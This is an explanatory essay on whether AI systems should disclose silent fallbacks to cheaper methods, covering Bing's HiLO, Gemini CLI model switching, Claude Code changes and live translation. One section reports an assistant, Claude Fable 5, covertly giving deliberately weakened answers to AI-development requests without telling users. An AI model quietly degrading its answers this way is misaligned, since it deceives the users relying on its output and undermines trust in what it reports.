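# Should AI systems disclose when they fall back to approximation under time pressure?

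## What is a fallback to approximation, and what counts as disclosing it?

Some computer systems, such as live translators, voice assistants, search engines under heavy traffic, and the software that helps a driver brake, have to answer within a limited time. When the usual method would finish too late, many of them switch to a faster, rougher one. This switch is a fallback. The answer often has the same form and tone as any other, so the person relying on it may have no way to tell that less work went into it. Whether the system should disclose the switch is partly an engineering question and partly a moral one. Answering it requires being clear about what counts as a fallback and what counts as disclosing it.

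Live translators work under time pressure because they have to translate one sentence while the speaker is already on the next. *Redefining Machine Simultaneous Interpretation* (Zhang, Yang and Nakamura, 2026) describes a system that translates into Chinese using techniques borrowed from human interpreters. When a speaker says "These are the morphology level, these are the morphology level embeddings", it can leave out the repeated half. It can also cut a long sentence in two, merge clauses that mean much the same, and replace a repeated noun phrase with a pronoun. In one of the paper's examples, "This is uh a simple example" becomes a clean Chinese sentence with no sign that anything was cut. Listeners don't need the "uh", but they might well need a qualification that was cut in the same way.

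Latency is the delay between a request or event and the system's output. Published figures vary considerably in which delays they include. *Context-Aware Subtitle Translation on CPU* (2026) reports a mean of 140 milliseconds per subtitle and none above 500, but this covers only the time from when the server receives a request to its last piece of output, and excludes any delay the browser adds. Koshkin, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Translation and Transcription Through Speech-to-Text Causal Alignment*, measure their speech translator's lag in two ways, one of which includes the hardware delay.

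A deadline is the time by which an output must arrive to be useful or safe. In *Scheduling Data-Intensive Workloads in Large-Scale Distributed Systems*, Stavrinides and Karatza (2025) classify deadlines by the consequences of missing them. A result that misses a soft deadline loses value gradually, as when a program responds slowly to a click. A result that misses a firm deadline is worthless but does no harm, as when a video player discards a frame that arrives too late to show. Missing a hard deadline does damage, and their example is a late analysis of a patient's monitoring data.

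*Generative AI for Video Translation* (2025) measures whether a system can keep up with a continuous stream by dividing the time needed to process a stretch of speech by the length of that stretch. A ratio above 1 means the translator is falling behind. If ten seconds of speech take twelve seconds to process, the ratio is 1.2, and after a minute of speech the translation is twelve seconds late and the delay is still growing.

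A fallback is a switch, made while the system is running, from the usual method to one that needs less computation and is typically less accurate, because the usual method would miss its deadline or overload the system. The system is in a degraded mode while one or more fallbacks are active. *Failure-Aware Long-Form Translation* (Yu, 2026) describes a working example, a web service that translates long documents in chunks with large language models. Each request has 240 seconds, of which the main models get 170. If they fail or run out of time, the service keeps the sentences that are safely finished and sends the rest to another language model for at most 35 seconds. It then tries a conventional machine-translation service for at most 20 seconds and reserves 10 more for an emergency machine translator. The service rejects a machine translator's output unless it covers all the remaining text,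 because otherwise a timeout could produce a partial translation that looks plausible.

### Trading time for quality

In *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, Dean and Boddy (1988) proposed anytime algorithms for planning problems where the time available to respond varies. These procedures can stop at any point and still return an answer, whose value depends on how long they have run. Zilberstein (1994), in *Real-Time Robot Deliberation by Compilation and Monitoring of Anytime Algorithms*, separates three kinds of value: certainty (how likely the answer is to be right), accuracy (how close it is to the exact answer) and specificity (how much detail it gives). A procedure that improves only in specificity gives a correct but vaguer answer when it stops early, whereas the early answer from one that improves in accuracy may be some distance from the exact answer.

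A performance profile is the curve of expected quality against computing time. One of Zilberstein's illustrations has the form Q(t) = 1 − e⁻ᵗ. With t in seconds, quality reaches about 0.63 after one second, 0.86 after two and 0.95 after three, so the third second adds far less than the first. A conventional program produces nothing until the run ends and then gives the full result, a profile that Ibargüengoytia, Sucar and Vadera (2013) call "one shot" in *Any Time Probabilistic Reasoning for Sensor Validation*. Profiles give only expected quality, and Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues (2002) note in *Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors* that the profile on a given problem is generally unknown. A system that stops early can therefore record how long it worked, but it usually has much less information about how far off its answer is.

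Anytime algorithms are either interruptible or contract algorithms. An interruptible algorithm can be stopped without warning. A contract algorithm needs its time limit in advance so it can be set up to finish by then, and it may return a meaningless result if interrupted sooner. Contract algorithms are often easier to build because they can use simpler data structures. A general way to make a contract algorithm interruptible is to run it with a time limit of 1 unit, restart it with limits of 2, 4, 8 and so on, and return the result of the longest completed run when interrupted.

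This method wastes time in two ways. Longer runs replace the results of earlier, shorter ones, and an interruption discards whatever run is in progress. Angelopoulos and Kamali (2020), in *Contract Scheduling With Predictions*, point out that the worst time to interrupt is just before a run ends, when nearly all of its time has been used but its result is not yet available.

| Length of current run | Time at which it ends | Longest run finished just before then | Elapsed time divided by that run |
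|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 7 | 2 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 15 | 4 | 3.75 |
| 16 | 31 | 8 | 3.875 |

The ratio in the last column approaches 4 but never reaches it. If the longest finished run has length 2ᵏ, the next run ends at time 4 × 2ᵏ − 1, so the ratio is at most 4 − 1/2ᵏ. If the system is interrupted at any time t after the first run, it has therefore completed a run of length at least t/4. A processor four times as fast would make up for not knowing the deadline.

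Making each run twice as long as the one before minimizes the worst-case loss. If each run is *a* times as long as the last, that loss is a²/(a − 1), which is 4 for doubling and 4.5 for both tripling and growth by half. Bernstein and colleagues cite a proof that no schedule does better than 4 on a single processor, and show that the best possible figure drops to about 2.6 with two processors and 2.1 with three. Angelopoulos, Bienkowski and colleagues (2024) explain in *Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice* that correctly predicting when the interruption will come can cut the loss to 2, while keeping the guarantee of 4 for bad predictions. However, an interruption just before the predicted time can push the loss back to nearly 4.

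Engineers of real-time systems developed a similar idea for scheduling. Liu, Lin and Natarajan, in *Scheduling Real-Time, Periodic Jobs Using Imprecise Results*, call a process monotone if its intermediate result never gets less accurate as it runs longer. In imprecise computation, each task has a mandatory part, which must finish for the result to be acceptable, and an optional part that refines it. The scheduler may cut the optional part short when time is scarce. Liu, Lin and colleagues (1991) present the technique as a way to give the user an acceptable approximation whenever the exact result would be late, which is nearly the definition of a fallback. Stavrinides and Karatza give the example of a video server that, when the network is congested, sends some frames with only their base layer and omits the layers that sharpen the picture. In cars, *Scheduling Parallel and Distributed Processing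 for Automotive Data Stream Management System* (2017) treats calculating navigation as mandatory and communication with the roadside as optional. The designer decides where the mandatory part ends by judging what is good enough, and the scheduling theory takes that judgement as given.

It also assumes that more time never makes the answer worse. Language models that write out long reasoning before they answer come close to this, though nobody designed them to. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) cut off the reasoning of several open-weight models at points between 10 and 90 per cent of its full length, on mathematics and programming problems, and forced an answer. Later cuts mostly gave higher accuracy, with a few exceptions for one model. After early cuts on hard problems, however, the models went on reasoning inside the answer, which sometimes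 grew to ten times its normal length, so cutting the reasoning short may save little time.

Asking the models to hurry, instead of cutting them off, worked on easy problems. On hard ones, some models abandoned their reasoning almost at once and gave wrong answers, and accuracy fell by up to 30 per cent. Wu and colleagues call this "panic". An engineer building a fast mode on such a model can't assume that its quality will decline gradually.

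### The limits of the term

Many systems approximate without falling back. Zhang and colleagues' translator chooses at every step whether to translate, wait, cut, drop or condense, based on the average quality and lag of each option. Condensing is part of its usual method, and it can condense even when it is keeping up. A translator that condensed only once it was four seconds late, and otherwise translated everything in full, would be falling back, even if a listener heard the same words from both. Stavrinides and Karatza describe a similar pair of designs for cloud software. In one, an application returns an approximate result only when something forces it to, such as its deadline or another application's urgent need for the processors. In the other, every application runs only its mandatory part. An anytime algorithm that stops early is falling back if the system would normally have let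 it run longer, but not if it always gets the same two seconds.

Catching up doesn't have to involve a fallback either. Koshkin and colleagues trained their translator on examples in which words are held back and then released in a burst, so that it would learn to recover from a delay. They did not train it to shorten its translations, and it does not switch to a second method that needs less computation.

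A fallback is different from an ordinary error. A language model working normally, with time to spare, can return a fluent translation that omits most of the source's paragraphs. Yu's service checks for this in longer passages, rejecting a translation if it keeps fewer than 70 per cent of the paragraphs and its length in characters is less than 15 per cent of the source's. Milder omissions can still get through, and these are errors but not fallbacks, because the system did not switch methods. The output of a fallback may also be flawless, since the term describes how an answer was produced, not whether it is right. Because a fallback is an event in the program, software can record it when it happens, whereas an error can't be disclosed until someone notices it.

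Refusals are usually easy to tell apart from fallbacks because the user doesn't get what they asked for, but in Yu's service both can give the reader the same kind of text. If a model's content filter blocks a passage, the service tries other translators and may end up using the same machine translation it would have used if time had run out. Only a switch forced by time or load is a fallback in the sense used here. Yu also warns that an implicit refusal can look like ordinary text.

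A permanent change of product is not a fallback. Suppose a company replaces the model behind its assistant with a smaller one, for everybody, to save money. Customers may have a legitimate complaint, but the smaller model is now the usual method, and no deadline or surge of traffic triggered the change. The boundary is not sharp, because a company could keep the large model but set the load threshold so low that it hardly ever runs, and at some point the smaller model has become the usual method. The definition doesn't specify that point, which is awkward when the company still advertises the large model.

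### The forms disclosure can take

Whether a fallback is acceptable, whether it must be disclosed, and to whom are separate questions. Yu holds that a complete machine translation is better than a silent gap in the document. Someone could agree and still think that the reader doesn't need to know about the fallback, or that only the engineers do. Likewise, a fallback that makes a car unsafe is still unsafe if a warning light comes on.

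A notice is any signal to the user, in words, sound or display, that a fallback is active or has affected an output. A fallback is silent if the person relying on the output gets no such signal, even if information about it is available elsewhere. In Yu's service, the last message for each chunk carries a marker when the text came from machine translation. The marker goes first to the browser software, which can then show the reader the source text for comparison or offer a retry. If that software ignored the marker, the fallback would be silent even though the service had recorded it correctly.

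Components can also act on such information. *Energy-Aware Scheduling of Task Graphs with Imprecise Computations and End-to-End Deadlines* (2019) uses a model in which a task that receives an imprecise input gets a longer mandatory part to compensate. Developers are another audience, including those who build a product on another company's model and may learn of a switch only if that company tells them. An auditor, such as a regulator or an outside researcher, is likely to care more about how often a system fell back over several months, and for whom, than about a single sentence of disclosure.

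A system can disclose a fallback before, during or after it happens. A warning that traffic is heavy and answers will be rougher lets a user wait or ask something simpler. An indicator that stays lit while the system is in a degraded mode shows its current state but doesn't single out any particular output. A label on a finished paragraph comes afterward, when the reader can still check the text or request it again. A log entry also comes afterward, but it may go unread for months.

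Disclosures vary just as widely in how specific they are. The least specific is a standing notice, a general warning given once, for example in the terms of use, that outputs may sometimes be approximate. The most specific is a notice tied to one output, such as a note that a particular paragraph came from a simpler translator because time ran out. Notices in between leave out either the cause of the fallback or which sentences it affected. The hardest detail to supply is how much worse the result is, since a performance profile gives only the quality to expect on average.

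## What do overloaded search engines and AI assistants do to their answers?

Yu's translation service gives each request its own time limit and changes method when the time runs out. But search engines handle huge numbers of requests on the same machines, so a surge of traffic can delay all the requests at once. Their engineers therefore try to cut the work per request as load rises, before answers start arriving late.

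### Switching off the extras

An overloaded service can most easily cut what its users can do without. Brownout, a technique for cloud applications, does this automatically. Cristian Klein, who helped propose it, summarizes it in *Report from GI-Dagstuhl Seminar 16394* (2017). Programmers mark parts of an application as optional, such as the code that fetches recommendations or comments. A controller then measures the response time and adjusts the probability that a page includes the optional content, to hold the response time at a target.

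Suppose the basic page takes 20 milliseconds of computing and the recommendations take another 80. If each visitor is shown recommendations with probability p, the average page takes 20 + 80p milliseconds. Showing them to a random half of visitors instead of all cuts the average from 100 milliseconds to 60, so the same machines can serve two-thirds more visitors.

Leaving recommendations off a page is unlikely to mislead anyone, but leaving off comments might, because the page may look just like one that nobody has commented on.

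Brownout also hides the overload from other software. Klein points out that once the controller holds response times steady, neither response time nor processor use shows that capacity is short, so components that don't account for brownout may make bad decisions. A load balancer, which distributes requests among servers, might send more traffic to a server that looks healthy only because it is leaving out content. Klein's group designed a load balancer and an admission controller that account for brownout.

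*Energy Efficient Scheduling of Application Components via Brownout* (2017) applies the technique to saving electricity and suggests that providers could offer users a discount while some services are off. The discount would be a form of disclosure if customers knew the reason for it.

At Meta, people decide when to turn features off. *Defcon* (Meza, Gowda and colleagues, 2023) describes a system in which product developers define "knobs" for their features, and site operators use them to turn off the less critical features when demand surges or infrastructure fails. The system also tests the knobs automatically, so operators have some idea what each one saves and how much it harms the product.

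### How Bing makes its results cheaper

A search engine can't skip ranking its results, so when it is short of computing power it has to rank them less thoroughly. Risvik, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *HiLO* how Microsoft does this at Bing, which has over a billion monthly users. The HiLO system, short for High Load Optimizer, has been in production since 2025. Before that, each of the services that together answer a search monitored its own load and reduced its own work when necessary.

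The old arrangement kept Bing available more than 99.95 per cent of the time, but it could not guarantee the quality of the results. In one incident, a new feature increased the number of calls to a service that ran a model for several parts of Bing. A spike in load lasting less than ten minutes then pushed that service past its limit in one data center. Its safeguards kept it running, but the programs that depended on it went on calling it, and errors spread. The share of repeated queries that got identical results fell from the usual 90 per cent or so to about 63 per cent, and took more than four hours to recover. Relevance dropped by 1.11 points.

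Bing measures relevance with OneDCG, a normalized version of a standard score called discounted cumulative gain (DCG). DCG is usually calculated by dividing each result's relevance by log₂(i + 1), where i is the result's position on the page, and adding up the resulting values. A relevant page counts fully in first place and half as much in third, so moving good results down the list lowers the score even if they all remain.

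HiLO coordinates the cuts that services used to make separately. Each service reports a load factor, a single number for how close it is to overload. Services can calculate this number differently, as long as a higher number means a higher risk. For example, a service limited by the network uses the length of its queue, while one that runs a large model uses how busy its graphics processors are. HiLO combines the reports for a data center, and every two minutes it picks one of six product states, from L0 (normal) to L5 (the most degraded). The state sets a level for every participating service. Web search and image search can be in different states at the same time, even when they share services.

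Microsoft's engineers work out the states in advance, which often takes weeks or months. The owners of each service list what the service could skip and estimate how much each cut would reduce load and quality. The engineers then combine these cuts into states, test them, and discard or adjust any state that hurts users' experience or the company's metrics too much. The table gives the savings for one expensive ranking model and for a reranking service.

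| State | Calls to the ranking model | Processor use in the reranking service | Loss of relevance from either set of cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | −3% | −5% | under 0.1 points |
| L2 | −7% | −10% | under 0.1 points |
| L3 | −13% | −23% | under 0.1 points |
| L4 | −22% | −33% | 0.1 to 0.25 points |
| L5 | −29% | −36% | 0.1 to 0.25 points |

Bing reduces calls to the ranking model by sending it fewer of the several queries that one search can generate and giving it fewer documents to evaluate. A good page that the model never evaluates can't benefit from its ranking. In L4 and L5 the design also removes layers from the model, which makes each call 7 or 12 per cent faster. Microsoft had validated this step but not yet put it into production when the paper appeared. Skipping the model altogether would lose far more than 0.5 points. Under load, both Bing and dialogue assistants can also keep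 cached answers for longer before refreshing them.

HiLO is a clear case of a fallback. Under normal conditions, Bing always uses the version that takes more computation. When it detects an overload, it first tries to spread the extra traffic across other data centers, and switches to lighter processing only if that isn't enough. Some other systems use a classifier to send each query to a lighter or heavier model, whatever the load.

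### What the cuts cost users

In January 2026, nine surges in user traffic crossed Bing's overload threshold, and HiLO managed all of them. They lasted from about ten minutes to three hours and peaked at between 1.02 and 2.38 times the data center's baseline peak. Relevance fell most in the largest surge, by 0.425 points, which was within the limit of 0.5. Bing always spent less time in a degraded mode than the surge lasted, because spare capacity absorbed part of the extra traffic.

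Fallbacks can also happen when traffic is ordinary. In one Asia-Pacific data center, a problem with a model caused overload for about six hours a day over two days, while traffic was 0.94 times the baseline peak. Relevance fell by 0.14 points. On another occasion, Microsoft took a large US data center offline for more than 30 hours of maintenance, and two others handled its traffic. One of them spent 16.7 hours in a degraded mode, mostly in the two mildest states. People searching at those times had no visible reason to expect worse results.

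Relevance scores measure only part of what users lose. Before a degraded state goes live, Microsoft tests it on a small share of real users, typically 0.5 per cent at first, and compares them with everyone else. Risvik and colleagues report results for the two mildest states, L1 and L2. Short-term retention did not change. Bing's measure of very fresh content fell on desktop by about 11 per cent in L1 and 15 per cent in L2, and by nearly as much on mobile. Mobile users reworded their searches 3.49 per cent more often in L1, a sign that the first results had not satisfied them. The 1.93 per cent rise on mobile in L2 was not statistically significant, nor were the much smaller rises on desktop.

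These are all relative changes. If 20 in every 100 mobile searches normally led to a reworded search, L1 would raise that to about 20.7.

Unchanged retention is weak evidence that hardly anybody minds. People may keep using a search engine because they don't know that a page of results was worse than usual. An average can also hide a loss that falls mostly on a few users. Someone looking for a soup recipe probably loses nothing when the results are a little stale, but someone checking this morning's train cancellations may mistake an old page for the latest news. A fact is material if it would change how a reasonable user relies on an output, so the same fallback could be material to the train passenger but not to the cook.

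The published tests stop at L2, and Risvik and colleagues warn that freshness and engagement can get worse in deeper states even when relevance holds up. The tests also compare degraded results with normal ones rather than silent fallbacks with announced ones, so they don't show whether a notice would have saved people some rewording or just discouraged them.

### Who finds out

Bing's services log the current product state with every page of results, so Microsoft can look up afterward which results came from a degraded mode. The paper describes how engineers use these records to monitor the system but mentions no notice to users. Bing presumably wouldn't need to detect anything new to notify them, since its services already have the state when they produce the results.

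Microsoft's business staff asked for cuts that accounted for the value of different traffic, and HiLO can degrade low-priority requests before high-priority ones. Two people who type the same query at the same moment could therefore get results of different quality.

Copilot Search, the conversational search tool within Bing, visibly scales back as load rises. It first moves its tab to the right, then removes extra suggestions and other features, and finally hides the tab. Users get no explanation when the tab disappears, but they can tell that they aren't getting a full answer from it.

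A fallback that works well can hide a problem from its own operators. A shortage of model capacity once degraded Bing every day, in several data centers, for more than two weeks. Relevance and error rates stayed within their limits and the results became consistent again soon after each episode, so the problem looked less serious than it was. Klein described the same effect in brownout, on a smaller scale. Microsoft now tracks how often, how deeply and for how long Bing degrades, separately from the quality of its results. A user who sees one results page at a time has little chance of noticing a problem that engineers with a record of every page misjudged for two weeks.

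### Assistants that switch models

An AI assistant under load can hand the question to a smaller model, which is simpler than what HiLO does. Gemini CLI, Google's coding assistant for the command line, did this soon after its release, when demand was higher than Google had expected. In *So, how exactly does Gemini CLI decide between Pro and Flash?*, an announcement from the project on GitHub, ryanjsalva explains that two or more slow responses made the tool switch from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the lighter Flash model for the rest of the session.

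Gemini CLI displayed a message when it switched models. A user's post in Google's developer forum, *Gemini CLI on Windows*, quotes the message, which began "Slow response times detected" and named both models. The notice was specific, giving the cause and the substitute in one line. Its weakness was that the fallback continued after the servers had recovered, so anyone who overlooked the message would have kept getting Flash's answers. The GitHub announcement also describes a hoped-for time when "you won't have to think about which model is being used", an aim in some tension with telling users about a switch.

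Google has since moved toward asking first. According to Gemini CLI's documentation, when Gemini 3 Pro is overloaded, the tool lets the user choose between trying again and falling back to 2.5 Pro. *Model routing* lists an exception for some internal jobs, such as prompt completion, where the tool switches models without asking. Those jobs start on the smallest model and move to larger ones, so this is not a fallback in the sense used here. Asking suits a programmer who may prefer to wait, but it would be tiresome on a search page that normally loads in under a second.

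A notice can also be wrong. The head of the search company Perplexity said that the company sometimes used substitute models at peak demand and that a bug had displayed the wrong model's name, according to *Perplexity AI Silent Model Substitution*, a blog post by the software vendor remio.

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, states in *Model output quality* (2025), an entry on its status page, that it never intentionally lowers model quality because of demand. Outsiders who want to check this have to test the served model themselves.

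### When users learn of lower quality

In 2026 Anthropic twice had to defend changes that made Claude's answers worse. Both cases show how people react when they believe a company has concealed a drop in quality. Neither is evidence of how often latency fallbacks occur, because the first was a changed default and the second had nothing to do with time pressure.

Claude Code is Anthropic's programming assistant, and its effort setting controls how much the model reasons before it answers. On March 4, 2026, Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium. Anthropic explains in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that on high, the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In internal tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results with much less latency on most tasks. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added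 startup notices and an on-screen selector to make the setting more prominent, but most people stayed on medium. On April 7, Anthropic reversed the change, which it called "the wrong tradeoff".

Users of Claude Code could change the default back. Customers on the Pro versions of Anthropic's desktop app and its Cowork product could not at the time, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*.

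Many users complained that Anthropic had not properly told them. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that a pop-up in the program had flagged the change, which was made after feedback that Claude was using too many tokens, the units of text that a model processes. A spokesperson added that the change was in the changelog, the public list of updates. Both sides may be right about the facts, since people often dismiss a pop-up without working out how it will affect their work. It is also unclear why many users stayed on medium after the later notices. They may have been content with it, or they may never change settings.

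A second change, on March 26, comes closer to a fallback. When someone returned to a session after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to drop the model's older reasoning from the conversation once, so the session would resume faster. Because of a bug, it kept dropping reasoning at every later turn. This made Claude forgetful and repetitive until Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10. In its account, Anthropic mentions a dialog that explained the new effort setting, but no notice for this change.

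Anthropic's motive for dropping the old reasoning is unclear. Its summary gives latency as the reason, while its fuller explanation cites reducing users' costs when they resume a session. InfoQ (2026) quotes a commenter on the forum Hacker News who suspected that Anthropic wanted to cut its own costs. Dropping the reasoning would serve all three purposes, and outsiders can't tell which one was decisive. A disclosure rule that covered only switches made to save time would therefore be easy to avoid.

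The changes overlapped, so the complaints can't all be attributed to the lower default. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, wrote that Claude Code was sloppy and ignored instructions even with effort set to maximum, which the default can't explain. As at Bing, the people who could see the most of the system were slow to find the problem. Anthropic had trouble telling the early complaints apart from the usual variation in feedback, and its own tests did not reproduce the problems at first.

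Anthropic's second controversy involved deliberate concealment. On June 9, 2026, it released Claude Fable 5 with limits on requests about developing frontier language models, such as building the infrastructure to train them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model's safety document, says the company worried about speeding up other developers whose safeguards might be weaker. Users saw a notice when a flagged request about cybersecurity or biology went to an older model. For flagged requests about AI development, Fable gave the answer itself with deliberately reduced abilities, and users saw no notice.

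Willison (2026) quotes the original passage, which Anthropic has since replaced, in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. The passage listed three possible methods: altering the prompt, steering the model's internal activity, and applying a small amount of extra training. Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 per cent of organizations.

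Anthropic had technically disclosed the limits, in a passage of the 319-page system card that was there on launch day. Readers could learn from this standing notice that Fable would weaken some answers, but not which ones. The damage therefore extended well beyond 0.03 per cent of traffic, because any AI researcher who got a poor answer now had to wonder whether the model had failed or its answer had been deliberately weakened.

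The backlash began within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that it came from both open-source researchers and AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage". The next day Anthropic apologized and said it would make the limits visible. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduces the company's original reasons for hiding them. Anthropic said that a visible safeguard takes time to get right because it has to be robust against people probing it to find its boundaries. A hidden one could have a narrower target, so the company could release it sooner with very few false alarms. Anthropic told Goldman that users might see more false alarms as it refined the visible version.

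Some of the anger was about the restriction itself, not the secrecy. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast.ai, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everybody else, and Willison wanted the company to drop the restriction entirely. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Anthropic kept it, citing national security and its terms of service. Still, Fable launched with visible restrictions on other subjects, and the criticism centered on the hidden one. Concealment probably made the anger worse, although AI researchers also had the most to lose from that restriction.

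Bing's engineers use shortcuts to get the best results they can in the time available when the search engine is overloaded, whereas Fable's hidden limits were designed to make its answers worse. A user who learned about both might forgive Bing's shortcuts much more readily.

The revised system card shows how much a visible fallback can lower the quality of results. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of programming tasks, Fable fell back to the older Opus 4.8 in about a fifth of its attempts and scored 84.3 per cent. The same underlying model without Fable's extra safeguards scored 88 per cent, and Opus 4.8 alone scored 82.7. These fallbacks happened for safety reasons, not to save time.

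In Anthropic's own apps, a flagged request now goes to the latest Opus model, and the user sees which model handled it. By default, developers who build on Fable get a refusal with a reason. If they opt in to an automatic fallback, the response records the switch, but the developers decide whether to tell their own customers.

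## What does live translation leave out when it cannot keep up?

Live translation is limited by computing power and also by how many spoken words a minute a listener can follow, which a faster computer can't change. If the speaker goes faster than that for long, the translation either falls further behind or leaves something out.

### When to wait and when to speak

A simultaneous translator starts translating a sentence before the speaker finishes it. It processes speech in short pieces, and after each one, a set of rules called the policy determines whether it outputs more of the translation or waits. Waiting adds delay but usually improves the translation, because the next few words may change the meaning of earlier ones. A simple policy follows a fixed schedule, such as staying three words behind the speaker. Another kind retranslates the speech so far at each step and outputs only the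 opening words that successive attempts have in common.

Some newer models learn the timing along with the translation. One is Babelfish, an open model for English and Chinese that takes in 320 milliseconds of speech at a time. To work out when each part of a translation should appear, Deng, Li and colleagues (*Babelfish*, 2026) took a model that normally translates finished recordings and gave it a translation along with longer and longer stretches of the speech. At each step they recorded the probability of each token (a word or part of one). A token counts as ready once its probability reaches about 37 per cent of its value for the full recording (a log-probability within 1.0). In one example, a token's probability rose from about 0.03 per cent after 1.6 seconds of speech to 58 per cent after 1.92. Tokens must also come out in order, so two that were ready sooner had to wait for an earlier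 part of the sentence.

Some translators can revise text on the screen. Papi, Polák and colleagues (2024) call this re-translation in *How "Real" is Your Real-Time Simultaneous Speech-to-Text Translation System?*, a survey of 110 papers. The finished text can be about as good as if the system had waited for the whole recording, but readers have to find the changes and reread them. In 93 of the papers, the systems only add words.

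A system that speaks its translation can't revise what it has already said. *SimulS2ST-Omni* (He, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a Chinese-to-English speech translator. At a setting with little delay, the system had received only the Chinese word for a lectern when it said "It's called a podium" and then fell silent. At a slower setting, it received the whole phrase and said "It's called the sage on the stage". Revisable captions could have replaced "podium" moments later, and the visible correction would have given readers some notice of the mistake.

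### How late the translation really is

Researchers often report a delay that excludes computing time. It measures how long the system waits for speech, and laboratories can compare it easily because it doesn't depend on their hardware. But listeners also wait for the computer, so only a figure that includes computing time matches the delay they experience. Papi and colleagues recommend always reporting the first figure and adding the second where possible.

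Length-adaptive average lagging, a common measure of delay, is the average time by which the translated words trail an ideal schedule that spreads them evenly over the speech. If ten seconds of speech become 20 words, the schedule has a word every half-second starting at zero, so the fifth word is due at two seconds. If it appears at 4.5 seconds, it is 2.5 seconds late.

Including computing time is harder than it looks. The speaker keeps talking while the computer works, so much of the computing overlaps with the speech. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *CA*, found that the standard calculation ignores this overlap and adds up all the computing since the recording began. Their correction carries over only the work that is unfinished when the next segment arrives:

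new backlog = max(0, old backlog + computing time − length of the segment)

For a 25-second recording, the standard calculation put the last word at 39.6 seconds and the corrected one put it at 26.3. When the system ran as a live service, it finished after 27.0 seconds on average. In a separate test on short clips, the average lag was 0.95 seconds excluding computing time and 1.35 seconds including it.

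Producing speech takes more computing than producing text. In He and colleagues' tests, computing time added about two seconds to the delay. Their translator can process one to twelve seconds of speech at a time. One-second segments should give the shortest delay, but they required at least 1.54 seconds of computing for every second of English speech. Computing took less time than the speech itself only when segments were four seconds or longer. A designer who aims for the shortest delay can therefore end up with a translator that can't keep up.

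Many published tests would miss this. In more than 80 per cent of the papers that Papi and colleagues surveyed, the translator received speech already cut into short segments, nearly always by hand. Polák, Papi and colleagues (2025), in *Better Late Than Never*, point out that such tests treat segments independently and let the system finish translating each one with no further delay once it ends. The tests therefore leave out the backlog that would carry over from one sentence to the next in a lecture.

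Deng and colleagues tested four commercial services between October 30 and November 1, 2026, by sending them speech in real time and recording when the translated text arrived. The table shows their results for continuous recordings, beside those for Babelfish and another open model, Hy-SimulMT. Quality is a score out of 100 from COMET, a neural network that compares a translation with the original and a reference translation.

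| System | Delay includes computing and network? | Quality, English talks | Delay, English talks | Quality, Chinese speech | Delay, Chinese speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babelfish | No | 86.8 | 1.50 s | 77.8 | 1.97 s |
| Hy-SimulMT | No | 85.2 | 2.15 s | 75.1 | 1.91 s |
| Qwen3.8-LiveTranslate | Yes | 86.6 | 4.07 s | 77.5 | 3.56 s |
| Seed LiveInterpret 2.0 | Yes | 86.2 | 2.51 s | 78.0 | 2.82 s |
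| GPT-Realtime-Translate | Yes | 84.1 | 4.50 s | 74.5 | 4.15 s |
| Gemini 3.5 Live Translate | Yes | 83.1 | 1.98 s | 72.2 | 2.06 s |

The first two rows can't be compared with the others on delay. The requests also came from mainland China, and those to the GPT and Gemini services went through proxies, so customers elsewhere may wait less. All the delays are for text, and speaking the translation would add to them. Babelfish comes partly from Timekettle, a company that sells translation devices and so has an interest in the outcome. On the English talks, Seed ranked first and Babelfish fifth of the six by BLEU, an older score that counts the word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation.

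On another set of recordings, Deng and colleagues subtracted about half a second from GPT-Realtime-Translate's delay because they attributed that half-second to an overloaded server. This makes the comparison of the models fairer, but a customer would still have had to wait the extra time.

These figures don't measure how much a translator leaves out. Deng and colleagues warn that good scores on their two neural quality measures don't rule out omissions, and they exclude empty outputs from their delay averages. Polák and colleagues define true latency as the average time a user waits for a given piece of information to appear in the translation. That average covers only translated words, so skipping a difficult phrase can shorten the measured delay. Only the quality score could then reflect the loss, and it may also miss it.

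He and colleagues come closer to measuring what translations preserve by having a language model judge whether they convey the key information correctly and clearly. Seed LiveInterpret 2.0 passed 44 per cent of the time from English to Chinese and 65 per cent from Chinese to English. Their own system passed 63 per cent of the time from Chinese to English when it processed five seconds of speech at a time, and 73 per cent when it processed eight.

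### A backlog that keeps growing

In a hypothetical lecture, the speaker talks at 180 words a minute and the translator's voice is capped at 150 because listeners would struggle with anything faster. If we assume for simplicity that each word of the original needs one word of translation, the backlog grows by 30 words a minute. Each minute of the lecture takes 72 seconds to say in translation, so the translator is 12 seconds late after one minute and two minutes late after ten. A faster processor would not reduce this delay, although it would fix an identical delay caused by a processing ratio of 1.2.

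If words arrive at 180 a minute and the translator can speak only 150, it has to drop or condense 30 words a minute, or one in six, to keep up. In general, if words arrive at rate r and the translator can speak at rate c, the share to cut is 1 − c/r. Delaying the cuts makes them larger. A translator that cuts nothing in the first minute starts the second 30 words behind. It then has 210 words to cover and time for only 150, so it must cut two words in seven to catch up by the end of that minute.

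How much the translator leaves out depends heavily on the speaker's habits. If the lecturer pauses for 12 seconds after every minute of talking, the translator can catch up without leaving anything out. If 15 of the 180 words are "um" and repetition, dropping them removes half the excess, but the translator still has to cut 15 words that the lecturer meant to say.

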